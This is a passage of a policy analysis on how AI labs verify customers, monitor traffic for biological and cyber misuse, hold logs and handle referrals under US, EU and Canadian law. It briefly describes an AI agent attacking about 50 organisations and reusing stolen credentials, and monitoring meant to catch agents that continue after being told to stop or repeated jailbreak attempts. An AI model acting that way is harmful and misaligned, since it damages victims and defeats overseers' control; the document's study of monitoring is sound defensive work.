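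Applicants who fail usually keep the access they already had. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and lets refused applicants try again after seven. OpenAI gives no further details about a failed verification, and its staff cannot override the result. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer blamed a failure on software misreading the language of an ID. The reply said that support staff could not reset the check or allow another attempt. OpenAI now says that some applicants may be able to retry or appeal.

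Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats passing an identity check as a substitute for monitoring. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its cyber programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models, and OpenAI does not include zero data retention with Daybreak approval. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind comes closest to replacing monitoring with checks. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations need additional approval to move up to the Research tier, which has the stronger model and less strict monitoring.

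### Lessons from cloud computing and DNA synthesis

The US government has considered requiring similar checks by cloud providers, which rent out computing power. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that US providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and those customers' owners. The rule would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department took comments until late April but issued no final rule that year. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order, so the revocation did not rule them out, but they had not taken effect.

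Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an analysis by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that judged know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules and other regulation. European privacy law, for instance, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. European banks can keep copies of passports because European law requires them to check their customers, but an American rule would not give a cloud provider the same legal basis. This is a serious problem for a rule that covers every foreign customer. A lab that checks only people who want help with dangerous virology can much more easily justify asking for their IDs.

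Companies that make DNA from genetic sequences sent by customers are the nearest precedent in biosecurity. Many of them verify the customer's identity and compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the sequence matches one, staff ask where the customer works and whether the order fits their research. US government guidance from 2010 recommends this approach, and a 2023 revision extends it to end users who buy through someone else.

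The guidance is voluntary, though Goemans and colleagues note that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers with robust screening. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still lists DNA screening among the gaps in protection against biological misuse.

A lab could follow the same order by checking identity at the start and saving harder questions for requests that look dangerous. DNA companies also put those questions to the customer, who can often answer in a sentence. Their task is easier, though, because they can hold a shipment until they get an answer and can compare the order with a list of known sequences, whereas a lab has no such list for questions about biology.

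### What a lab gains from knowing the customer

Most people planning a crime would rather not verify their identity first. If enough of them are deterred, misusers will be rarer among verified customers than among unverified ones, so a strange request from a verified customer is more likely to have an innocent explanation.

KYC also makes bans harder to evade. The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around hers by using a second ChatGPT account. If every account required an ID, a banned person would need someone else's documents, and a banned company would need a new registration and a different representative.

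Once a lab has verified who its customers are, it can match its scrutiny to the risk. It could let a hospital discuss viruses in detail while watching an anonymous new account more closely. It could also call a named person about a flag, which would often be faster and less intrusive than reading weeks of requests.

### Where the checks fail

Genuine scientists can also misuse models. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic described five such cases, according to Gounder. An employment check might well have confirmed that these scientists worked at real institutions. Scientists who pass such a check but have bad intentions may also be especially dangerous, because they have training and equipment that novices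 lack.

A thief can also use a verified customer's account. This is presumably why the trusted access programmes have so many security requirements. Anthropic will require Defense Access customers to use phishing-resistant logins from 15 December 2026, and OpenAI checks whether individuals applying to Daybreak use hardware security keys. These measures make theft harder, but they don't stop employees from misusing their own logins.

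The imagined biotech firm's biggest problem is its end users. Its own dozen staff could apply for GPT-Rosalind, but OpenAI does not allow the model in customer-facing products, so the firm's online tool would have to run on a more restricted model. Anthropic's cyber programme also does not yet accept products that let outside customers prompt the model. A security company can still do the work itself and send its clients the finished results.

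The firm could check its own users, just as one bank relies on another to check the people behind a payment. It knows their employers, and the lab could use safety identifiers to see which user had sent each request. But the lab would have to trust those checks, and a small firm losing sales might not make them very strict. Banning resale is simpler for the labs, but then customers with outside users gain least from KYC, even though they most need a way to separate honest users from dangerous ones.

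Strict checks also favour large, established and American institutions. OpenAI offers its academic route to GPT-Rosalind only to labs at US universities. It limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create high friction for some legitimate researchers. A two-person company in Kenya working on a livestock vaccine may have no accreditation and no contract with OpenAI, and its documents may be in a form the software reads badly, but none of this is evidence about its intentions.

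The checks create another collection of sensitive data. A company called Persona holds the ID images and selfies for Anthropic, whose staff can view the records when they need to, for instance to handle an appeal. TechRadar reports that the plan worried some users. People can't change their face after a leak as they could a password. The cyber programmes also collect the names of people who test important systems, and that list would be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

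Some customers will avoid these checks by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No lab can then check who they are or read their requests. Goemans and colleagues argue that giving a model more computing power while it answers can narrow the gap between open-weight models and the strongest proprietary ones, so a misuser may not need to get past a lab's safeguards. Checks on cloud customers might catch someone who rents the hardware, but not someone who owns it. Stricter KYC will also make open-weight models more attractive to honest researchers, so it is best to reserve demanding checks for capabilities that those models don't match.

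### Should a verified customer face less human review?

Suppose the invented lab, with its million customers and ten misusers, has verified half of its customers. One misuser passed the checks, and the other nine are in the unverified half. The classifier still flags 90% of misusers and 0.1% of innocent customers. On average, it flags 0.9 misusers and 500 innocent customers in the verified half, for a precision of about 0.18%. In the unverified half, it flags 8.1 misusers and 500 innocent customers, for a precision of about 1.6%.

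If reading an innocent customer's traffic does 5 units of harm and missing a misuser does 1,000, human review is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5%. A single flag is then enough to justify reading an unverified customer's traffic. It is not enough for a verified customer, so the lab should wait for a second signal or ask what the requests were for.

In this calculation, verification changed the probability of misuse but not the threshold. Trusted access can also change the threshold, because the customer gets answers that the public model would block. If a misuser with that access could do five times as much harm, the threshold would fall to 5 / 5,005, or about 0.1%. The verified customer's 0.18% would be above it, and the lab should read the flagged traffic after all. The case for less scrutiny is therefore stronger for a verified customer using an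 ordinary model than for one who has gained a more dangerous model, and labs have good reason to keep monitoring their trusted customers.

The lab should also consider whether the request fits the customer's stated purpose. A gene therapy firm that asks how to spread a toxin through the air should get no benefit from its verified status. Similarly, Goemans and colleagues suggest that a classifier warning combined with a spike in computing use could justify a cloud provider inspecting selected logs, unless the activity fits a verified user's legitimate purposes.

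A clever misuser would state a purpose that covers the dangerous questions. For example, someone who wanted to work on a virus would apply as a virologist. The AI lab should therefore give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as years of published research, than to what the applicant says. It should also ignore verified status when an account shows signs of theft, such as logins from an unfamiliar country.

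### Does a refusal need an independent check?

A refused applicant loses no existing access, and the lab learns much less from an identity check than from reading a customer's work. But a refusal can still do serious damage as labs put their best biology and security models behind these checks. If a lab turned down the biotech firm and approved its main competitor, the firm might fall behind without having broken a rule. As with bans, the applicant could also be a competitor of the lab itself.

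Requiring independent sign-off before each refusal would not help much. Applicants have no special access while they wait, so an extra approval would only make them wait longer. A review after the refusal would suit them better if the lab gave a reason specific enough to answer and someone other than the original decision-maker reviewed the case. Such a review could take a few minutes for a misread passport. An outsider could also examine a sample of refusals to see whether the lab mainly refused small companies or applicants from certain countries.

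Withdrawing access is different because the customer may have built its work around the model. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend or end access at its sole discretion, and Anthropic reserves similar discretion in its cyber programme when it sees activity that violates its policies. For a company that depends on the model, losing access is effectively a ban, so the lab should need the same evidence and approval as for a ban.

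A failed identity check should not count as a flag. Applicants fail because of blurred photos, expired passports and mistyped registration numbers, and a lab that treated failure as suspicious would end up reading people's traffic because they had submitted a poor photo. Honest customers who heard about this would have a reason not to apply.

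## Can a lab catch misuse without reading its customers' data?

A lab can use identity checks to learn who a customer is but not what the customer does with its access, so labs still want records of the traffic. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on who should hold those records and who may read them after software finds something suspicious.

### What zero data retention leaves out

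OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse unless it has approved a customer for zero data retention (ZDR). *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, describes ZDR as one name for several promises, each with its own conditions.

Some features have to store data to work. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and may keep data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days. The API does not always block these features for ZDR customers, so a developer at the imagined biotech firm could upload a file of virus designs without realising that ZDR didn't cover it.

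The more important exception lets Anthropic keep a chat flagged as suspicious for up to two years, even if the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). This would rarely affect most businesses, but the biotech firm's everyday work can trigger classifiers, so Anthropic could store the research the firm wanted to protect. OpenAI has a narrower exception for images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

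### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended ZDR for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It now requires prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, unless it has expressly authorised an exception. Customers could keep ZDR for older models, or turn on storage in only one workspace. The biotech firm could therefore run its online tool on Fable in one workspace and do its unpublished research with an older model in another.

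Anthropic justified the rule by pointing to state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and repeated jailbreak attempts, which it said show up only across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case like this from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent attacking roughly 50 organisations handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Software that deleted each request after answering it could easily miss that these requests were connected.

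By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic gives an automated flag as an example of what would justify access, so there may be other grounds. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged the content or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers can get logs of access to their data, which should let the biotech firm see whether a reviewer has read its research.

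A reviewer at Anthropic needs a reason to read a customer's data, and the access is recorded, but nobody outside the company has to approve it. Many businesses in regulated industries found the storage itself difficult, because a company that gives another vendor custody of sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

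On 19 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* to keep zero data retention for its most advanced models, and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). PSP checks related requests together, in addition to the existing check on each request.

A ZDR customer's records stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's software analyses them together for patterns such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an AI agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. When it finds one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the activity's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can look up the requests in its own records and choose whether to send any to OpenAI, for instance to support an appeal.

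PSP keeps the content from OpenAI's employees, but OpenAI's software still has to read it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks the design is workable but verification is the hard part. A customer has no easy way to confirm that the signal contains only what OpenAI promises.

Convective reports that OpenAI began rolling out PSP on 22 September. After written notice, OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR for a model from a particular customer and keep that customer's content on its own servers, encrypted and closed to human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. It may also keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI calls this Safety Retention.

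### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it developed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Customers can keep the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials and for other serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons.

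When the software finds a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect. According to Pogorelec, the case contains no prompts or answers, so the team would presumably have to look up the conversations in its own storage. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read those conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to assign staff to review the alerts.

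In the September design, customers chose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A bank could therefore move its records and still let Anthropic's staff review flagged content. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, though the cloud provider bills for storage. Customers lose some features, such as submitting requests in large batches.

EFS was in public beta by late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Eligible customers can use EFS on Anthropic's platform or through Amazon and Google, and Anthropic plans to add Microsoft. Amazon operates the safeguards on Bedrock, and Google operates them on the version of Claude it manages.

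For a limited time, Anthropic lets eligible organisations that are moving to EFS use the Fable models under ordinary ZDR for their own internal business applications. Certain products built on Claude may extend the option to their business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's classifiers and enforcement systems still apply, and it can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

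### How the designs move the gate

The main options as of early December 2026 differ in who can read a customer's flagged content.

| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who may read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard terms for its most capable models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, EFS with ZDR | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |
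| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | On OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | On OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's reviewers |

When the customer holds the records and reviews its own alerts, the lab needs the customer's agreement to look further, so the customer in effect operates an authorization gate. The customer has a stake in the outcome, because the alert may be about its own employee, paying client or management. It still meets the definition of independence used for an outside decision-maker, because it did not build the case and does not answer to the lab.

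The customer also controls only whether OpenAI reads its requests. OpenAI can still restrict a customer based on a category and a severity, even if no one there has seen the requests. The biotech firm might then have to prove its innocence by handing over the research that PSP was supposed to keep private.

These designs could also make false flags harder to fix. Anthropic does not use the content it monitors under EFS to train its classifiers, according to Pogorelec. If a classifier kept mistaking gene therapy for weapons work, each firm might clear its own alerts, and Anthropic might not learn of the error unless customers reported it.

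### An honest firm with a rogue employee

If a scientist at the biotech firm used the firm's account over three weeks to plan something dangerous, software that links the requests could detect it under any of the arrangements in the table.

Review by the customer works best here. The firm can read the requests in full, compare them with the scientist's assigned projects and check what is in the freezer, while a reviewer at the AI lab would have only the text. If thieves were using the firm's credentials, the firm could also tell more easily than the lab that the activity was not its own.

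But in a company of a dozen people, the person who receives the alerts may be the one who caused them, or a close friend. The firm should send alerts to someone who doesn't use the model for research and can't delete the records. A firm that finds the culprit may also prefer to dismiss them quietly, without telling the lab or the police, and the culprit could open a personal account the next day. OpenAI already requires customers with trusted biology access to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A similar duty for customers who review their own alerts would partly address this problem.

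While the firm investigates, the lab can still block dangerous answers without anyone there reading them.

### A firm that is itself the misuser

If the firm's managers are planning an attack, the alert goes to them. It may show them which behaviour the software noticed, so they can change it and try again. They also control the records and could presumably destroy them. A lab could, however, make continuous storage a condition of access and treat missing records as grounds for suspension.

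A customer's reassurance is weak evidence, as the invented lab from the base-rate example shows. Its classifier flagged 9 misusers and about 1,000 innocent customers. Suppose 3 of the 9 were misusing companies and the other 6 were honest companies with a rogue employee or stolen credentials. If every customer reviewed its own alert, the honest companies might find most of the 6 culprits, and no outsider would read the innocent customers' work. But the 3 misusing companies would report finding nothing, just as the innocent customers would.

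About 0.3% of these reassurances would come from a misusing company, which is roughly the probability of misuse for a flagged customer before anyone checked. In the earlier cost example, the lab needed a probability of about 2% to justify reading the biotech firm's designs, so it would need more evidence, such as repeated severe alerts, to look further.

With that evidence, OpenAI could switch the firm to Safety Retention and read what its classifiers flagged. But it must first give written notice, and the terms appear to cover only later use of the model. A misuser who received the notice could stop or move to another supplier. Anthropic could withdraw the firm's interim ZDR, which would also alert the firm. Either lab could suspend the firm, which would end the lab's own help to the project but leave the lab with very little evidence to give the police.

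Such firms should be rare among customers who hold their own records, because labs approve these customers individually, though approval is no guarantee.

### A reseller with unknown end users

The biotech firm's online tool is harder to monitor because its users work for the firm's clients. The interim ZDR offer would not normally cover the tool, since serving other companies is not an internal use. Anthropic is working to support EFS for products whose customers are also eligible, but until then the firm would probably have to accept 30-day storage to run the tool on Fable.

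If the firm did hold the records, it could match an alert to a researcher and call their employer, which the lab can't do. It would have to weigh making that call against the risk of losing a paying client. Some clients might also rather have their unpublished designs read by a stranger at an AI lab than by the firm, which works in their field and could be a competitor.

Even under ZDR, OpenAI can limit a single end user if the firm sends safety identifiers, or the whole organisation if it does not. A misuser who spreads the work over several resellers is much harder to catch, because each reseller stores only part of the pattern. If one reseller buys Claude through Amazon and another through Google, different companies may also do the monitoring. Resellers can send Anthropic profiles of their end customers, which contain no prompts and which Anthropic retains even under ZDR. These profiles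 might help Anthropic notice that two suspicious users are the same person.

The firm could also make the tool harder to misuse. Anthropic suggests limiting end users to approved prompts or to questions about a particular collection of documents. A tool that offered only a few standard gene-therapy tasks would give a weapons maker little help and should produce fewer ambiguous flags.

### What remains for an outsider to decide

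When customers hold their own records, routine human review doesn't need an outsider's approval, because the lab's staff can't do it. Independent sign-off matters instead for the decision to end that arrangement. OpenAI's terms for Safety Retention already set a standard of evidence, but OpenAI itself decides whether a case meets it. Requiring independent sign-off should cause little delay overall, because such decisions should be rare. An outsider could also decide whether to postpone telling the customer when the customer is the suspect. Customers who pay for privacy would probably accept secret review only if someone other than the lab had to approve it.

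The case for outside sign-off on bans is stronger when lab staff can't read the traffic. In the invented example, more than two thirds of bans would have been mistakes even after staff had read it, and staff who see only a category and a severity know less. An outsider could read the disputed requests inside the customer's own storage and tell the lab only whether they looked like misuse. The biotech firm could then defend itself without showing its designs to a lab that may sell competing tools. A customer might refuse, and a law firm with privileged documents might have to, so refusal alone shouldn't count as evidence of misuse. The lab could still reasonably block its most dangerous answers until an independent reviewer had read the requests.

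A lab making a referral would have little more than a company's name and a type of alert. The police in San Francisco had trouble even with a summary written by people who had read the conversation. Unless there were signs of an imminent attack, an outside reviewer should probably refuse to approve a referral based on the alert alone and, if the customer was not a suspect, ask the lab to seek the customer's explanation first.

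Customer-held review suits a bank with a round-the-clock security team. The biotech firm might not be eligible, or might have nobody free to check alerts. If it stays on standard terms, Anthropic's reviewers can open its flagged research without outside approval, so requiring independent sign-off before human review would matter most to customers of its size.

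## What does the law allow, and how has mandatory reporting worked?

US law leaves most escalations to the lab's judgment. It restricts what a lab may disclose to others more than what its staff may read, and requires a report to the authorities in only a few situations. The European Union imposes a broader duty to report, and Canada is debating a law that would push chatbot companies towards one. Banks and internet companies have had to report suspicious customers for decades, and their experience is the best guide to how such a duty would affect AI labs.

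### What a lab may read and disclose in the United States

The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. De Mello Barreto (2025) explains in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that it restricts companies from accessing users' communications but allows monitoring with the user's consent, in the ordinary course of business, or to protect the company's rights and property. Labs usually rely on consent because their terms mention monitoring, although lawyers often question whether a privacy policy is enough to establish it. The imagined biotech firm signed a contract, so its consent is fairly clear. The researchers who use its online tool may not know which lab's model is behind it, so their consent is more doubtful.

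The Stored Communications Act, part of the 1986 law, covers data on a provider's own servers. It hardly restricts the provider from reading that data. Its main rule is that a company serving the public may not disclose the contents of communications unless an exception applies.

The best-known exception is for emergencies. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that a provider may give the authorities a customer's communications if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider makes this judgment itself. The Act also allows disclosure with consent, to protect the provider's service, and when the provider finds evidence of a crime by accident. A lab that scans its traffic for misuse would have trouble claiming that it found such evidence by accident.

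The emergency exception fits a threat to shoot people tomorrow much better than it fits slow work on a virus. If the lab suspected one of the biotech firm's end users of a project that would take months, it might not be able to argue that it had to disclose "without delay". It would then have to rely on its contract with the firm or on the need to protect its service, so the legality of the referral could depend on the contract's wording.

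The Act protects account records, such as a customer's name, less strictly than contents. A provider may generally share these records with anyone outside government, so a lab could warn its competitors that it had banned the biotech firm, but it would need an exception to send them the firm's prompts.

How the Act applies to AI is unsettled. Congress wrote it for companies that carry messages between people, while a lab's model writes one side of the conversation. OpenAI has still cited the Act as one reason in asking a court to keep a user's ChatGPT conversations sealed.

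No general US law requires a lab to report a credible threat. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Van Dort concluded that OpenAI had broken no Canadian law, and would have broken no American law if the shooting had happened in the United States. Recent state legislation on AI incidents doesn't require such reports either. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state. SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to report certain critical incidents, such as a catastrophe their model contributed to, but a customer asking questions that look dangerous doesn't count as one.

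### When a private search becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable government searches, and police usually need a warrant to read someone's private messages. The amendment does not bind private companies. If a lab's employee reads the biotech firm's prompts on the lab's own initiative and sends them to the police, the private search rule normally lets the police read those prompts without a warrant.

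The rule stops applying if the company is acting for the government. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a man argued that Yahoo and Facebook had become government agents when they searched his accounts for child sexual exploitation, because federal law required them to report what they found. The appeals court rejected this because the companies had to report any exploitation they found but were "free to choose not to search their users' data".

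A law that ordered labs to scan every conversation for weapons work would remove that choice, and courts might then treat each scan as a government search. De Mello Barreto notes that a private search can also count as the government's if officials encourage it or take part in it enough. A police officer who asked a lab to look through the biotech firm's history might therefore make the evidence inadmissible, even if the lab was willing.

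A government official who approved a lab's searches would have to see the evidence, which would disclose the customer's communications to the government. The official's approval would also make it easier to argue that the search counted as the government's. A private outsider working under contract avoids most of these problems, and the outsider's written reasons could help the lab show that it searched for its own purposes.

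The private search rule also covers only what the private party actually searched. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a man's email attachments to known images of child abuse, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. The appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open them, though some other appeals courts have let the police rely on such matches. A classifier's flag on new text is weaker evidence than a match to a known image, so the case for a warrant should be stronger. If a lab sent the police a flagged conversation that nobody at the lab had read, the police might need a warrant to read it.

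Older cases help predict whether Congress could require labs to keep records of their customers or monitor them. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers and report certain transactions, partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records and the rules covered specific kinds of transaction. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records their bank keeps about them.

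Courts protect messages more strongly. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators obtained a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The appeals court held that they needed one, even though the provider could read the emails.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to get 127 days of location records from a phone company, because such records reveal so much about a person, cover so much of their life and are collected automatically. De Mello Barreto thinks these factors raise concerns about monitoring AI conversations, especially the first, since people tell chatbots intimate things. Automatic collection is the weakest factor for now, because users still choose to type their questions.

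A rule requiring labs to keep records of narrow categories of dangerous requests therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving in court, but a rule requiring them to monitor everything would be much more likely to be struck down. The biotech firm's requests would probably be less intimate than a person's chats, but they are more like emails than bank statements.

### Europe's duty to report threats to life

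Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or courts if it learns of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The article does not require the threat to be imminent, so a plan to release a virus next year could qualify. OpenAI's published standard for referrals from ChatGPT is narrower than Article 18.

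Van Dort describes this as a duty on large online platforms, but the article applies to hosting services of any size. It is less clear whether a lab is a hosting service, which the Act defines as a service that stores information provided by its users at their request. ChatGPT saves users' conversations for them to return to, which seems to fit. If the biotech firm uses an API under zero data retention, the lab stores almost nothing for it, so the definition fits badly. Thirty-day monitoring logs are a borderline case because the lab keeps them for its own purposes. Files that the firm uploads are more clearly stored at its request.

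On this reading, the lab might have to report a dangerous plan in an uploaded file but not the same plan in an ordinary prompt. EU lawmakers wrote these definitions before ChatGPT came out. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a cautious lab would probably act as if the duty covered everything it stores.

Article 17 of the Act also requires a hosting service to give reasons when it restricts or closes an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The service must describe the facts, name the rule, say whether software made the decision and explain how to challenge it. This covers business customers as well as consumers. If Article 17 applied to the lab that banned the biotech firm, an email that didn't name the rule would not be enough.

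Article 20 adds a free complaints process in which software can't make the decisions alone, and Article 21 lets users take disputes to certified outside bodies. But these articles cover only online platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public, and they exempt most small companies. Private chatbot conversations and API requests aren't published to anyone. Even where the articles apply, the outside body can't impose a binding decision, so it would not meet the definition of an authorization gate.

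None of these protections applies to a referral. The lab has to explain why it closed an account, but it doesn't have to tell the firm that it also contacted the police.

### What Canada's bill asks of chatbot companies

Canadian law allows but does not require companies to disclose personal information in an emergency. After Tumbler Ridge, ministers pressed OpenAI to change its practice, and in June 2026 the government introduced a bill covering both chatbots and social media.

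Canada's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and require chatbot companies to reduce the risk that their services produce harmful content or encourage violence. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. This helps users who want help and does not involve the police, but it also lets a determined attacker know that the software has detected something.

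The bill would require the Commission to publish guidelines on when companies "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but it would not require companies to notify the police. The guidelines would apply to content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously harm another person, and would also cover what information to send. Companies would have to publish their own criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how many times they had done so. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* reads this as a duty to publish policies and statistics rather than a duty to act.

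Guidelines can still have a strong effect. A company that ignored them would have a hard time defending itself in public or in court if one of its users then killed someone. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk is a much lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI looked for in June 2025. Companies that followed the guidelines might refer many more people, depending on how the Commission interpreted the phrase.

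The bill uses two standards of evidence for a different problem, child abuse material and intimate images on social media. A platform must take content down within 24 hours if it has reasonable grounds to *suspect* that it is such material. It must then hear from the user who posted it and decide whether it has reasonable grounds to *believe* that it is. The user can ask for reconsideration. A similar rule for labs would let them pause the biotech firm's access on suspicion but require stronger evidence to keep it closed.

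Most API customers would fall outside the bill. It covers chatbots that are available to the public in Canada, could simulate a lasting human relationship, and either have many users or have been specifically designated by the government. The biotech firm's tool has few users, and the lab that supplies its model probably isn't the tool's operator. The bill also specifies that it does not require companies to search for harmful content.

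Another provision would let a company's employees make confidential submissions to the Commission about harmful chatbot behaviour and the measures the company takes to comply with the law. Since a company would have no duty to call the police, an employee who disagreed with a decision not to call them might have nothing to report. The provision might therefore not provide the outside route that OpenAI's dissenting employees lacked.

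The bill is not yet law. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. On 1 December the culture minister told reporters he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. Even after the bill passes, the guidelines could take a long time. An opposition MP quoted in Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) said the government itself expected the regulator to need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance.

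### Can victims sue a lab for its silence?

Courts may create a duty to report before legislators do. Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families have filed dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI in California, accusing it of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. British Columbia has also sued. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

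These are allegations, and some public accounts come from people with a stake in them. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* is a page by Edelson, a law firm that was looking for clients among the victims' families. The firm repeats press reports that some employees wanted to call the police, and asks whether OpenAI's policies accounted only for the risk of reporting too much. The question is fair, but the page isn't independent evidence of the answer.

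In September, OpenAI asked a U.S. court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also argued that it had no duty to warn anyone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes its claim that it lacks the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI has made a similar argument in Florida, saying that it could not have known what a gunman at Florida State University was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

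The comparison with a psychotherapist comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and the student killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

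In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers whether similar reasoning could make OpenAI's failure to act negligent. There are some similarities. People confide in chatbots, and in this case OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and discussed whether to call the police. The company could also have acted with one phone call.

The differences are larger, particularly for API customers. A therapist is trained to judge whether a patient is dangerous, knows who the patient is, and can ask follow-up questions. OpenAI's reviewers had only text. A lab that found a threat in the biotech firm's traffic might not know who had typed it. California courts have also limited the therapist's duty to threats against identifiable victims. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he did after the county released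 him. The court found no duty to warn because he had not singled out a particular child. Someone planning a biological attack may likewise have no particular victim in mind.

It isn't clear that even therapists' duty to warn saves lives. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states before and after they adopted such duties and estimated that mandatory ones increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because dangerous patients stop confiding in therapists or therapists avoid them. The estimate depends on how similar the states are otherwise, but it is a reason to doubt that more reporting always reduces violence. Chatbot users who expect to be reported could switch to open-weight models even more easily than patients can change therapists.

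The Tumbler Ridge suits are still at an early stage. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a version of OpenAI's motion that became public on 7 December. In it, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Like the plaintiffs' claims, this is one party's account. The conversations became public because the judge, Jacqueline Corley, rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep them sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. A lawsuit over a referral from the biotech firm's traffic could similarly expose its unpublished designs, unless a judge protected them as trade secrets.

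The suits already give labs a reason to report more, whatever the court decides. Defending dozens of cases is expensive even if a lab wins them all, and no comparable group of plaintiffs is suing over unnecessary referrals.

### Banks and suspicious activity reports

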